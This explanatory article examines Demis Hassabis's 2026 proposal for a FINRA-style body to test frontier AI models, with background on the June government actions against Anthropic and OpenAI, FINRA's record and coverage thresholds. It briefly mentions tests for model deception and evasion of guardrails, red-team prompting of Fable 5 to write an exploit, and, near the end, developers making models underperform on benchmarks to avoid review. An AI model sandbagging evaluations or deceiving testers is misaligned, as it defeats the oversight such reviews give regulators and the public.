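# Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA-style body to test frontier AI models

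## What Hassabis proposed in July 2026, and what led to it

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up an organization to test the most capable AI models before their release. He made the proposal in a personal essay on Substack, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and expanded on it in an interview with the news site Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He modeled this "Standards Body" on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would pay most of the costs, and the federal government would oversee the work. Developers would at first submit their strongest models voluntarily,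 up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The Standards Body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Under Hassabis's proposal, a model would qualify if it passed set thresholds on benchmarks that the Standards Body chooses and regularly updates, and an organization that has built such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". Startups and academic groups with weaker models would be exempt. The plan would cover both open-weight and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights,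 so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the developer loses control of the model once the weights are published. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can still switch off access.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under the supervision of a government agency. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who proposed an SRO for AI before Hassabis did, lists its key features in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto its actions. By that definition, the Standards Body would not be a full SRO at first, because its initial stage would be voluntary.

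### The events of June

The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until the spring of 2026. Then in April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House prepared an executive order on reviewing such models but abruptly postponed it in late May. On June 2 it issued an order that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as nearly identical to the postponed one.

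That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model qualified, give the government access to it, and agree with officials on the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the model went to those partners. The public might wait longer, since the partners come first, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order also states that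 nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced a commercial model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on June 9: Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about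 the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models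 are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the controls had been lifted.

Nearly all of this technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. If that is right, the department imposed the controls over a weakness that its own testers did not find alarming. Anthropic objected to the procedure, but in the June 12 statement it accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent process set in statute and grounded in technical facts.

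Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. Its June 26 announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described the limited preview as a short-term step toward a broad release. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The White House cleared the full launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest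 model yet' after delay* (2026) gave the launch date as Thursday, July 9. Hassabis published his essay the following Tuesday.

Within a month, the government had used a legal order to pull one company's model after release and a request to hold back another's before release. Neither case ran under the June 2 order's framework, because the agencies had not finished writing it.

### Federal review since the summer

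The agencies met their deadline of August 1, and the framework has stayed secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then went to court (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

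On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release no part of any of them. The index of withheld records shows that the framework exists as a document. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists a seven-page file dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes protect, and privileged internal communications. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, from early November, reports that the office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

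Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the result is a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis published by the legal site Lawfare on October 13, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders still cannot find out which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may also share its models with foreign governments. He had set out the underlying argument in August, in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes there that no single step amounts to licensing, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. His case rests on the sequence of events. The government disclaimed any licensing power, used export controls against a company ten days later, and two weeks after that "asked" a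 competitor to delay a launch, which it then approved. After June 12, no developer could assume it was free to refuse a request. Conner also worries that secret rules could allow favoritism. Officials could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

People who agree with Conner on little else interpreted the events the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from June 26, treats the order as having created involuntary preapproval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) wrote in July of "a licensing system in disguise".

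The label seems fair for GPT-5.6. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but Axios reports that the company hoped to avoid Anthropic's fate, and it waited for clearance before launching. The label is harder to support for the framework itself, since both cases predate it and its critics have not seen the text. Developers outside the process and the public cannot tell whether the seven-page document contains clear criteria or deadlines. A published standard with a known set of tests would at least solve that problem.

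### Hassabis's reasons

Hassabis connected his proposal to the order and the two companies' troubles in the interview, where he called the treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" and asked for something more systematic. He mentions neither in the essay.

In the essay, Hassabis says he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. Frontier models already create cybersecurity problems, he says, and these may be followed by biological and nuclear threats, and later by the problem of controlling systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems given enough time, but he thinks they lack that time now because the labs are in a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology is advancing faster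 than anyone's understanding of it. Since the stakes are high and even experts disagree about what comes next, he concludes that the sensible course is "cautious optimism", backed by public policy that rewards responsibility as well as innovation.

The main part of the plan may not address this diagnosis. If the trouble is a race that leaves too little time, a review of up to 30 days at the end of each model's development adds very little. Coordinating a slowdown would add more, but Hassabis mentions that idea in only one clause, as something to hold in reserve. The review could, however, narrow the other gap, between what models can do and what anyone outside the labs knows about them.

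He was blunter with Axios. He called today's AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open-source models that no government can control could have those capabilities and much more serious biological and nuclear ones. He added that the danger would also come from the big labs' own, more powerful closed models. The 18-month figure appears only in the interview, and Axios reports no evidence for it, so it is best read as a guess by someone who sees unreleased models and runs one of the competing companies.

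That forecast explains why Hassabis wanted the Standards Body set up within "months", and ideally at work before the end of 2026. The voluntary stage might just fit that schedule, but the compulsory stage almost certainly would not if Thomas is right that a full SRO needs an act of Congress. By July Hassabis had already spent months privately briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials. He told Axios that what he was hearing from the administration was "very positive", and within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a FINRA-style plan of his own. Hassabis also said the other lab leaders agreed at a high level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already asked for binding rules, though from a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration.

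### Earlier versions of the idea

Thomas had published the idea in Lawfare on April 29, when he was still a law student. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) begins from the same race but explains how it discourages caution. A lab that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for the computing power behind its next model. His examples are Anthropic, which had dropped a safety guarantee for new releases on the ground that competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which had shortened its safety testing. Thomas argues that no lab can fix this alone and that antitrust law makes it risky for labs to fix it together, but that a rule binding all of them would remove the penalty for being careful.

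He gives three more reasons for choosing an SRO over an ordinary regulator. The knowledge needed to judge a model is held mostly by people inside the companies, and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit them. The technology changes faster than statutes or court precedents can. Some of the harms would be irreversible, so suing afterwards would not remedy them. In his design, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join the SRO. The agency would then recognize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which every major lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged, as the SRO. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company.

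Google followed on June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, when its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, presented Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). The white paper proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which would be independent, funded by industry, under federal oversight, and able to offer market salaries. The page that introduces the FARO links to Thomas's article, and the idea plainly draws on it, but Google's version is milder. In the near term, outside auditors would check once a year whether each lab had followed its own published safety framework, and before releasing a substantially new model, the lab would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Tests of compliance with common technical standards would come later,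 once such standards exist. As a temporary threshold for membership, Google suggests a training run of 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), though it admits that this is a poor measure of risk.

Hassabis credits neither predecessor in the essay. *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body*, a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, noted the similarity to Thomas's article almost at once. Thomas himself traced the idea from his April article through the FARO to Hassabis at the end of July. The influence may be less direct than the publication dates suggest, because Hassabis had been briefing people for months and some version of his plan probably existed before Google's paper came out.

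All three plans call for industry funding, federal oversight, a board of insiders and independent members, and standards that the body can revise without waiting for Congress. Hassabis would have the Standards Body, federal agencies and the US National Laboratories test the model itself from the start, instead of having an auditor check the paperwork, as Google proposed. The tests would check for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails, and in time the Standards Body would write some of them in secret so that labs could not train their models to pass. Thomas starts with a statute, whereas Hassabis would have labs take part voluntarily at first and face a binding requirement only after the tests had proved useful. Neither earlier plan includes the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis proposes.

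Unlike Thomas, Hassabis also names no supervising agency and proposes no act of Congress or penalties. Nor does he explain what would happen to the government's own review under the June 2 order. Google said explicitly that a FARO would run alongside the early access that national security agencies already get. Hassabis says only that the Standards Body would be "working with" federal agencies, so it is unclear whether a lab with a new model would face one 30-day review or two.

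## How FINRA works and how well it has done

FINRA, a nonprofit corporation, supervises about 3,200 brokerage firms and the roughly 630,000 people registered to sell securities for them. It licenses brokers, writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Most of its power comes from a statute, a supervising agency and penalties, all of which Hassabis left open.

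### Legal origin

FINRA's authority goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, which amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to let associations of brokers register with the SEC and discipline their own members under its supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. Joining was optional, but the act allowed members to deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. The NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

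The brokerage industry therefore moved from a voluntary body to a compulsory one, as Hassabis hopes the AI industry will. But the move took 45 years, and a statute backed even the voluntary body, while firms that stayed out faced a commercial penalty.

### Funding and board

FINRA receives no tax money. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), its 2025 operating revenue was $1,663 million after rebates to member firms. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. Another 23% came from charges for services such as registration and licensing exams, and 17% from contract work, including surveillance for stock exchanges. The staff shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, largely through a voluntary buyout. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists operating expenses of $1,224 million for 2026,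 about 10% below the previous year's budget.

FINRA also has a reserve portfolio of $2.3 billion, which it built mainly by selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. A new AI body would have no such reserve and would depend on industry money from the start.

FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and does not tie staff pay to them. Its board can spend them only on certain purposes, such as investor education or new technology. This removes the temptation to fine firms for the income, but not the temptation to go easy on the firms that pay the fees. FINRA has lately been returning some of those fees, $50 million from 2024 and $100 million from 2025. It attributes the surplus to unexpectedly heavy trading and high industry revenue. The second rebate came 17 months after FINRA announced a fee increase (Barnes, 2026, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members,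 17 months after announcing fee hike*).

Thomas counted 12 public and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board in July 2026. Under the rules in FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members. Ten seats are for the industry, one is for the chief executive and the rest are for the public. Seven of the industry seats are reserved for firms of particular sizes, so the biggest brokerages cannot take them all. Member firms elect governors to those seven seats, while the board appoints the public governors from a nominating committee's candidates. The chair can come from the industry despite the public majority. Scott Curtis, who has chaired the board since February 2025, is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James, and FINRA announced in July that member firms had reelected him as a governor.

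### How a rule takes effect

FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually after asking firms and the public for comments, and the board votes on it. In June 2026, for example, FINRA (2026) reported that the board had approved four proposals, including one to make remote inspections of brokers' offices permanent. FINRA then files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for further comment. The SEC can approve the rule or open proceedings on whether to reject it, as it did in April with a FINRA proposal on raising capital. Some minor changes take effect on filing, but nearly all rules need the SEC's approval. FINRA must also file changes to its fees. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though Thomas notes that it seldom edits them.

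Rule 4111, which deals with firms that have a long history of misconduct, shows how long FINRA rulemaking can take. FINRA first proposed the rule in 2019 and formally filed it on November 16, 2020 (FINRA 2021). The SEC asked for comments on December 4 (SEC 2020). FINRA amended the text twice, once to drop pending regulatory investigations from the events that would count against a firm. The SEC approved the rule on July 30, 2021 (Singer, *FINRA's Restricted Firm Rule*), and it took effect on January 1, 2022.

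The SEC stage alone lasted more than eight months. That may be quick for federal regulation, but AI labs often replace their best models sooner. Supporters of an AI body expect it to update its standards quickly, which it could do only if routine benchmark changes did not need this kind of approval.

Under the rule, FINRA each year counts the complaints, disciplinary actions and similar events on the records of each firm and its brokers, and compares the totals with thresholds for firms of that size. Exceeding a threshold only starts a review, as FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A firm has one chance to get back under the threshold by dismissing brokers. If FINRA still considers the firm a serious enough risk, it can designate the firm a "Restricted Firm" and make it lock up cash or securities in a special account, accept limits on its business, or both. Since June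 2023, FINRA has also shown the designation on BrokerCheck, its public database of firms and brokers.

By early 2026 FINRA had applied the rule to a firm called Spartan Capital and demanded the maximum deposit, $1,851,000. On March 2 Spartan asked for a hearing, and a hearing officer heard the case over four days in April and May. FINRA's decision (2026) is dated July 14. FINRA classes these proceedings as expedited, but this one took more than four months from request to decision. An AI lab that contested a failed test on the same schedule would wait over four times as long for a decision as the 30-day review takes.

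### How a disciplinary case proceeds

Most disciplinary cases begin outside the enforcement department. In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 routine, risk-based examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations prompted by something specific, such as a complaint. When examiners or the staff who monitor trading find a possible violation, they refer it to the enforcement lawyers. If the lawyers decide to recommend charges, they send the firm a "Wells notice" setting out their preliminary case, and the firm generally has 30 days to respond. A separate FINRA office must approve any settlement or formal complaint.

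*Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of cases against firms end in a settlement. LPL Financial, a large brokerage, settled one in December 2023. FINRA alleged that LPL had failed to track hundreds of thousands of trades its brokers made for clients, or to check whether the investments suited them. It also alleged that LPL had not collected required information, such as the customer's age, for another 2 million transactions. LPL paid about $6 million and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Bloomberg calculated in *Critics question Finra as watchdog's caseload plunges* (2024) that the payment equaled about two days of the firm's profit, and noted that FINRA had issued no press release.

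A firm that refuses to settle gets a hearing within FINRA, where the judges may include people from other brokerage firms. It can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body of up to 15 members with a majority from outside the industry. FINRA's board can also call the case in for review. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court. The process can take many years. FINRA (2026) lists two people whose one-year suspensions began only on April 6, 2026, in a case with a 2013 case number. The case was about warning signs that a firm had hidden from investors.

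Eckert, a law professor, and Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, wrote their review at FINRA's invitation. Many of their recommendations would give firms more chance to answer allegations before FINRA brings charges. They also suggest that the National Adjudicatory Council take back some of the power to review settlements that it long ago delegated to FINRA's staff. The review is useful on procedure but cannot settle whether FINRA is tough enough, because Eckert and Paredes took no position on whether there should be more or less enforcement and say they relied on interviews and their own judgment instead of data.

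### FINRA's record

FINRA brings far fewer enforcement actions than it did in 2015. Bloomberg counted 1,147 that year, 557 in 2018 and 426 in 2023, the fewest since FINRA was founded in 2007. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts differently, found 552 in 2024 and 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Penalties have also fallen. The table compares the 2014 totals in Eisenberg's *2015 FINRA Enforcement Actions* (2016) with those FINRA reported for 2025.

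| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $134 million | $77.6 million |
| Restitution to investors | $32.2 million | $17.1 million |
| People barred or suspended | nearly 1,200 | 422 |
| Firms expelled or suspended | 23 | 5 |

Fines rose by $11.6 million between 2024 and 2025. The number of brokerage firms has been shrinking for years, which would explain part of the decline in cases against firms. But FINRA also disciplines about a third as many people as it did in 2014, even though the industry ended 2025 with its largest registered workforce on record.

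FINRA told Bloomberg that it brings fewer cases because it has reduced the number of bad firms and brokers. It said its stricter rules had pushed many of them into businesses it does not regulate, such as insurance, and that it now sometimes combines several matters in one action. Gary Carleton, a former senior counsel at FINRA, saw no reason to think financial crime had declined, and the SEC's case numbers stayed fairly steady over the same period. Bloomberg also attributed part of the drop in cases to a review that began after Robert Cook became chief executive in 2016. Brokers asked for fewer and better cases, and the head of enforcement soon announced similar priorities. FINRA denies that the review reduced the number of cases.

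These counts are ambiguous, because a regulator that deters misconduct and one that overlooks it can both end up with few cases. The size of the penalties is easier to judge. Brad Bennett, who ran FINRA's enforcement from 2011 to 2017, has said that the fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars from time to time than to comply (quoted in *A FINRA for AI*, Kahn's 2026 assessment of Hassabis's plan). The LPL settlement fits that description, as does an April 2026 case in which FINRA fined J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25 million for failures, dating back to 2016, in supervising a broker who recommended large, concentrated positions in high-yield securities bought with borrowed money.

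Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it over investors. In a letter to Cook on August 28, 2024, Warren (2024) demanded an explanation for the fall in cases. According to Banking Dive, she wrote that the fall appeared to be part of "a deliberate deregulatory effort". The letter draws on Bloomberg's figures, so it adds more political pressure than new evidence.

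Rule 4111 is a more direct test because it required FINRA to find the most troubled firms and act against them. SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that often testifies for investors in lawsuits, searched the BrokerCheck records of nearly 3,400 active firms and found none labeled "restricted". Rozen (2024) reported this in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* in March 2024, nine months after the labels were due to start appearing. Kahn adds that SLCG found at least 13 firms that should have had the label, based on customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms. FINRA would not say whether it had restricted any firms, only that the process "is ongoing".

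SLCG's finding is weaker than it first looks because the 13 firms met SLCG's criteria and not necessarily FINRA's. Firms had received letters in 2022 offering them a chance to dismiss brokers with bad records, and lawyers told Rozen that their clients had done everything they could to stay below the threshold. The rule may therefore have changed firms' behavior without FINRA labeling any of them, although a dismissed broker could presumably look for work elsewhere. Still, FINRA had the information it needed to act sooner. *2024 Brokerage Firm Risk Rankings*, by SLCG's McCann, Qin and Yan, found that past complaints were very useful for identifying the firms likely to harm investors later. FINRA did eventually use the power in the Spartan case, but more than four years after the rule took effect.

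The rule also hardly affects the biggest firms. When FINRA tested its screening criteria on 2019 data, 1.3% of member firms met them but no large ones did, according to Longo in *Finra's Risky Broker-Dealer Rule Has Significant Gaps, PIABA President Says*. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms, and small brokerages have complained to Bloomberg that its examiners spend too long on minor violations by well-meaning firms. Neither group is neutral, but together their complaints suggest that FINRA is harder on small firms than on large ones. FINRA's record with large firms matters more for AI than its total number of cases, because nearly every company that the Standards Body would regulate is large and rich.

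### Other American SROs

According to Kahn, no federal agency except the SEC has a clear mandate in law to hand powers to SROs and supervise them. That is wrong. Congress has given at least three other agencies a similar role:

- **The electricity grid.** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Its authority comes from the Energy Policy Act of 2005.
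- **Futures trading.** The National Futures Association regulates futures brokers and other firms under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.
- **Horse racing.** The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which Congress recognized in a 2020 law, sets rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission.

The SEC has more power over FINRA's rules than the energy commission has over NERC's standards. The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself. The energy commission can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but, as Thomas points out, cannot punish an inadequate response.

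NERC may be the closer precedent for AI. A single grid failure can harm millions of people who never dealt with the company responsible, and the standards are highly technical. They were also voluntary for decades. Congress made them enforceable only after the August 2003 blackout, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

### How AI differs from brokerage

FINRA has thousands of members, so it can compare each firm with others of its size, and it can expel one without disrupting the market. An AI body would have only a handful, too few for statistical screening like that of FINRA's Rule 4111. Suspending one lab's best model would take a large share of the most capable AI off the market and send its customers to competitors, who might hold seats on the body's board. Thomas sees this rivalry as an advantage because labs will want their competitors scrutinized,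 but it also gives them a reason to press for rules that hurt a competitor more than themselves.

The harms are different too. Much of FINRA's enforcement comes after the harm is done, when it can fine the firm and sometimes make it repay the customer. Even so, the frauds of Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford, who both ran brokerages, went undetected for years. Investors can recover some of their losses, but nothing can reverse deaths from a pathogen designed with a model's help, so the Standards Body would have to catch such dangers before release. FINRA's closest equivalent is licensing brokers, and it administered more than 322,000 qualification exams in 2025. Those exams cover established law and practice, whereas a test of a new model may have to look for abilities that no earlier model had.

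FINRA's examiners also have settled rules to apply. They can check, for example, whether a brokerage collected a customer's age and investment needs. AI has no comparable rulebook, so an AI body would have to write standards before it could enforce them. Experts do not agree on how much help with hacking or biology makes a model too dangerous to release. In the June dispute over Fable 5, the Commerce Department and Anthropic had no agreed standard for deciding who was right.

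## Which models and companies would be covered

Unlike FINRA, which seldom has to decide who belongs, an AI body would have to set its own criteria for coverage. Hassabis would use benchmark scores. Models that score above the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and all others would be exempt, regardless of who makes them.

The Frontier Lab label would bring expectations beyond the pre-release review. Hassabis expects that review to become compulsory, but he speaks only of encouraging Frontier Labs to publish model cards (documents describing a model and its performance) with technical details, maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key personnel, and put enough resources into safety and security research. The labs would also work with the Standards Body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. Hassabis thinks the label would carry "significant prestige", so some companies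 may want it.

Hassabis does not say whether the thresholds would rise as models improve. If the Standards Body kept raising them, only the best few models would qualify, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen would drop out of review once enough better ones existed. If it fixed them at the level of ability it considers dangerous, it would cover more developers every year. The word "frontier" suggests rising thresholds, but his forecast fits fixed ones better, because the open-source models he expects to become dangerous by about January 2028 will probably be some months behind the best closed models. Fixed thresholds look safer, but they would exempt fewer small developers over time.

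### Benchmarks, compute and money

Most existing rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. More compute usually means a more capable model, so *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas benchmark scores are only available after testing a working model.

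The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Thomas would set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, which he says only a handful of models on the market exceed. He and Google both regard that figure as a stopgap until there is a standard based on capability. Google wants that standard to measure whether a model can meaningfully assist cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

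In its white paper *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's 2025 law, SB 53, also considers both compute and revenue. Developers above its compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

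Thomas and Anthropic disagree about whether to include startups. Thomas wants startups that develop new models to belong to the SRO, so that somebody represents their interests when the SRO writes its rules. He considers the cost of taking part trivial compared with the cost of frontier-scale computing. Anthropic would leave most startups out. Each position makes sense within its own plan, since Anthropic would put a government agency in charge and startups would not lose a vote by being excluded.

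An invented example shows how much the tests differ. Suppose a startup trains a model with 40 billion active parameters (the ones it uses at any one step) on 25 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations. The startup earns $60 million a year and spends $200 million on research. Thanks to good data and clever methods, its model scores 70% on a hacking benchmark, above the Standards Body's threshold of 60%.

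Hassabis's rule would cover this model. The model falls below Thomas's compute threshold by a factor of about 17, is also below the EU's threshold, and meets neither the compute nor the financial condition in Anthropic's test. If the startup used four times as much text, the total would rise to 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but still below Thomas's, and Anthropic's financial condition would still exempt the company. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate developers case by case, but he has in mind companies plainly structured to evade the rules, and this startup is below his threshold only because it is efficient.

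Such efficiency is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may make sense later.

### Gaming the line, and who should draw it

A developer that wanted to stay below a benchmark threshold could train its model to do badly on the relevant tasks, or submit it at a low-effort setting. A developer that wanted the prestige of exceeding the threshold could train its model for the test. The Standards Body would have to specify the test conditions, such as maximum effort with safety filters off, and might still struggle to tell a weak model from one scoring below its ability.

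Compute is harder to fake, but a developer can stay under a compute threshold by getting more ability from fewer operations. It can use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefiting from somebody else's computing. It can also let a smaller model work for longer on each answer, which uses the extra computing power after training. Or it could start from a published model and count only its own additional training. California tried to close that last gap by including compute used to modify or fine-tune a model in its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to JD Supra's *California’s New Regulations*.

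Anthropic's test has the same weaknesses, and because it covers only developers that meet both conditions, a developer can also avoid it by failing to meet one. A large company could, for example, lend chips to a subsidiary with little revenue and train its model there. To prevent this, the rule would need to count affiliated companies together.

Benchmarks are the best of these tests in principle because they measure the abilities people worry about, but they are also the least settled. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that benchmarks saturate (models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them) and that the results have unreported uncertainty. A borderline model might pass on one run and fail on the next. A sensible compromise would be to use compute to decide which developers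 must run the benchmarks, and the scores to decide which models need a full review. The body would also need the power to call in a model for review if it does surprisingly well for its size. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly prefers combining compute with other measures to using thresholds based on the developer. It advises making any threshold easy to update because all of them become obsolete.

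Hassabis would have the Standards Body set the thresholds. Thomas would have the supervising agency set them, with the SRO as adviser, because the thresholds determine who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, and established labs would gain from setting them to suit themselves. Anthropic also prefers an agency, which would review the criteria at least once a year with input from industry, academia and civil society. Google would accept either its FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is already "helping define what counts as an AI problem".

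A government threshold can be worse for outsiders than an industry one if it is secret, as it is under the June order. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know what the threshold was.

Thomas is right about the conflict of interest, but SEC-style approval of every new benchmark would be too slow. The agency could instead publish the level of danger that triggers a review and leave the Standards Body to choose and update the benchmarks that measure it.

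### Kimi K3 as a test case

On July 16, two days after Hassabis's essay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Moonshot said in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in the comparison. According to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026), the company published the weights on July 27.

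K3 would probably have qualified as Frontier-class on general ability. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reported that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence and put the gap between open and closed models at perhaps three to five months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that the benchmarks overstated its ability and guessed that the gap was six months.

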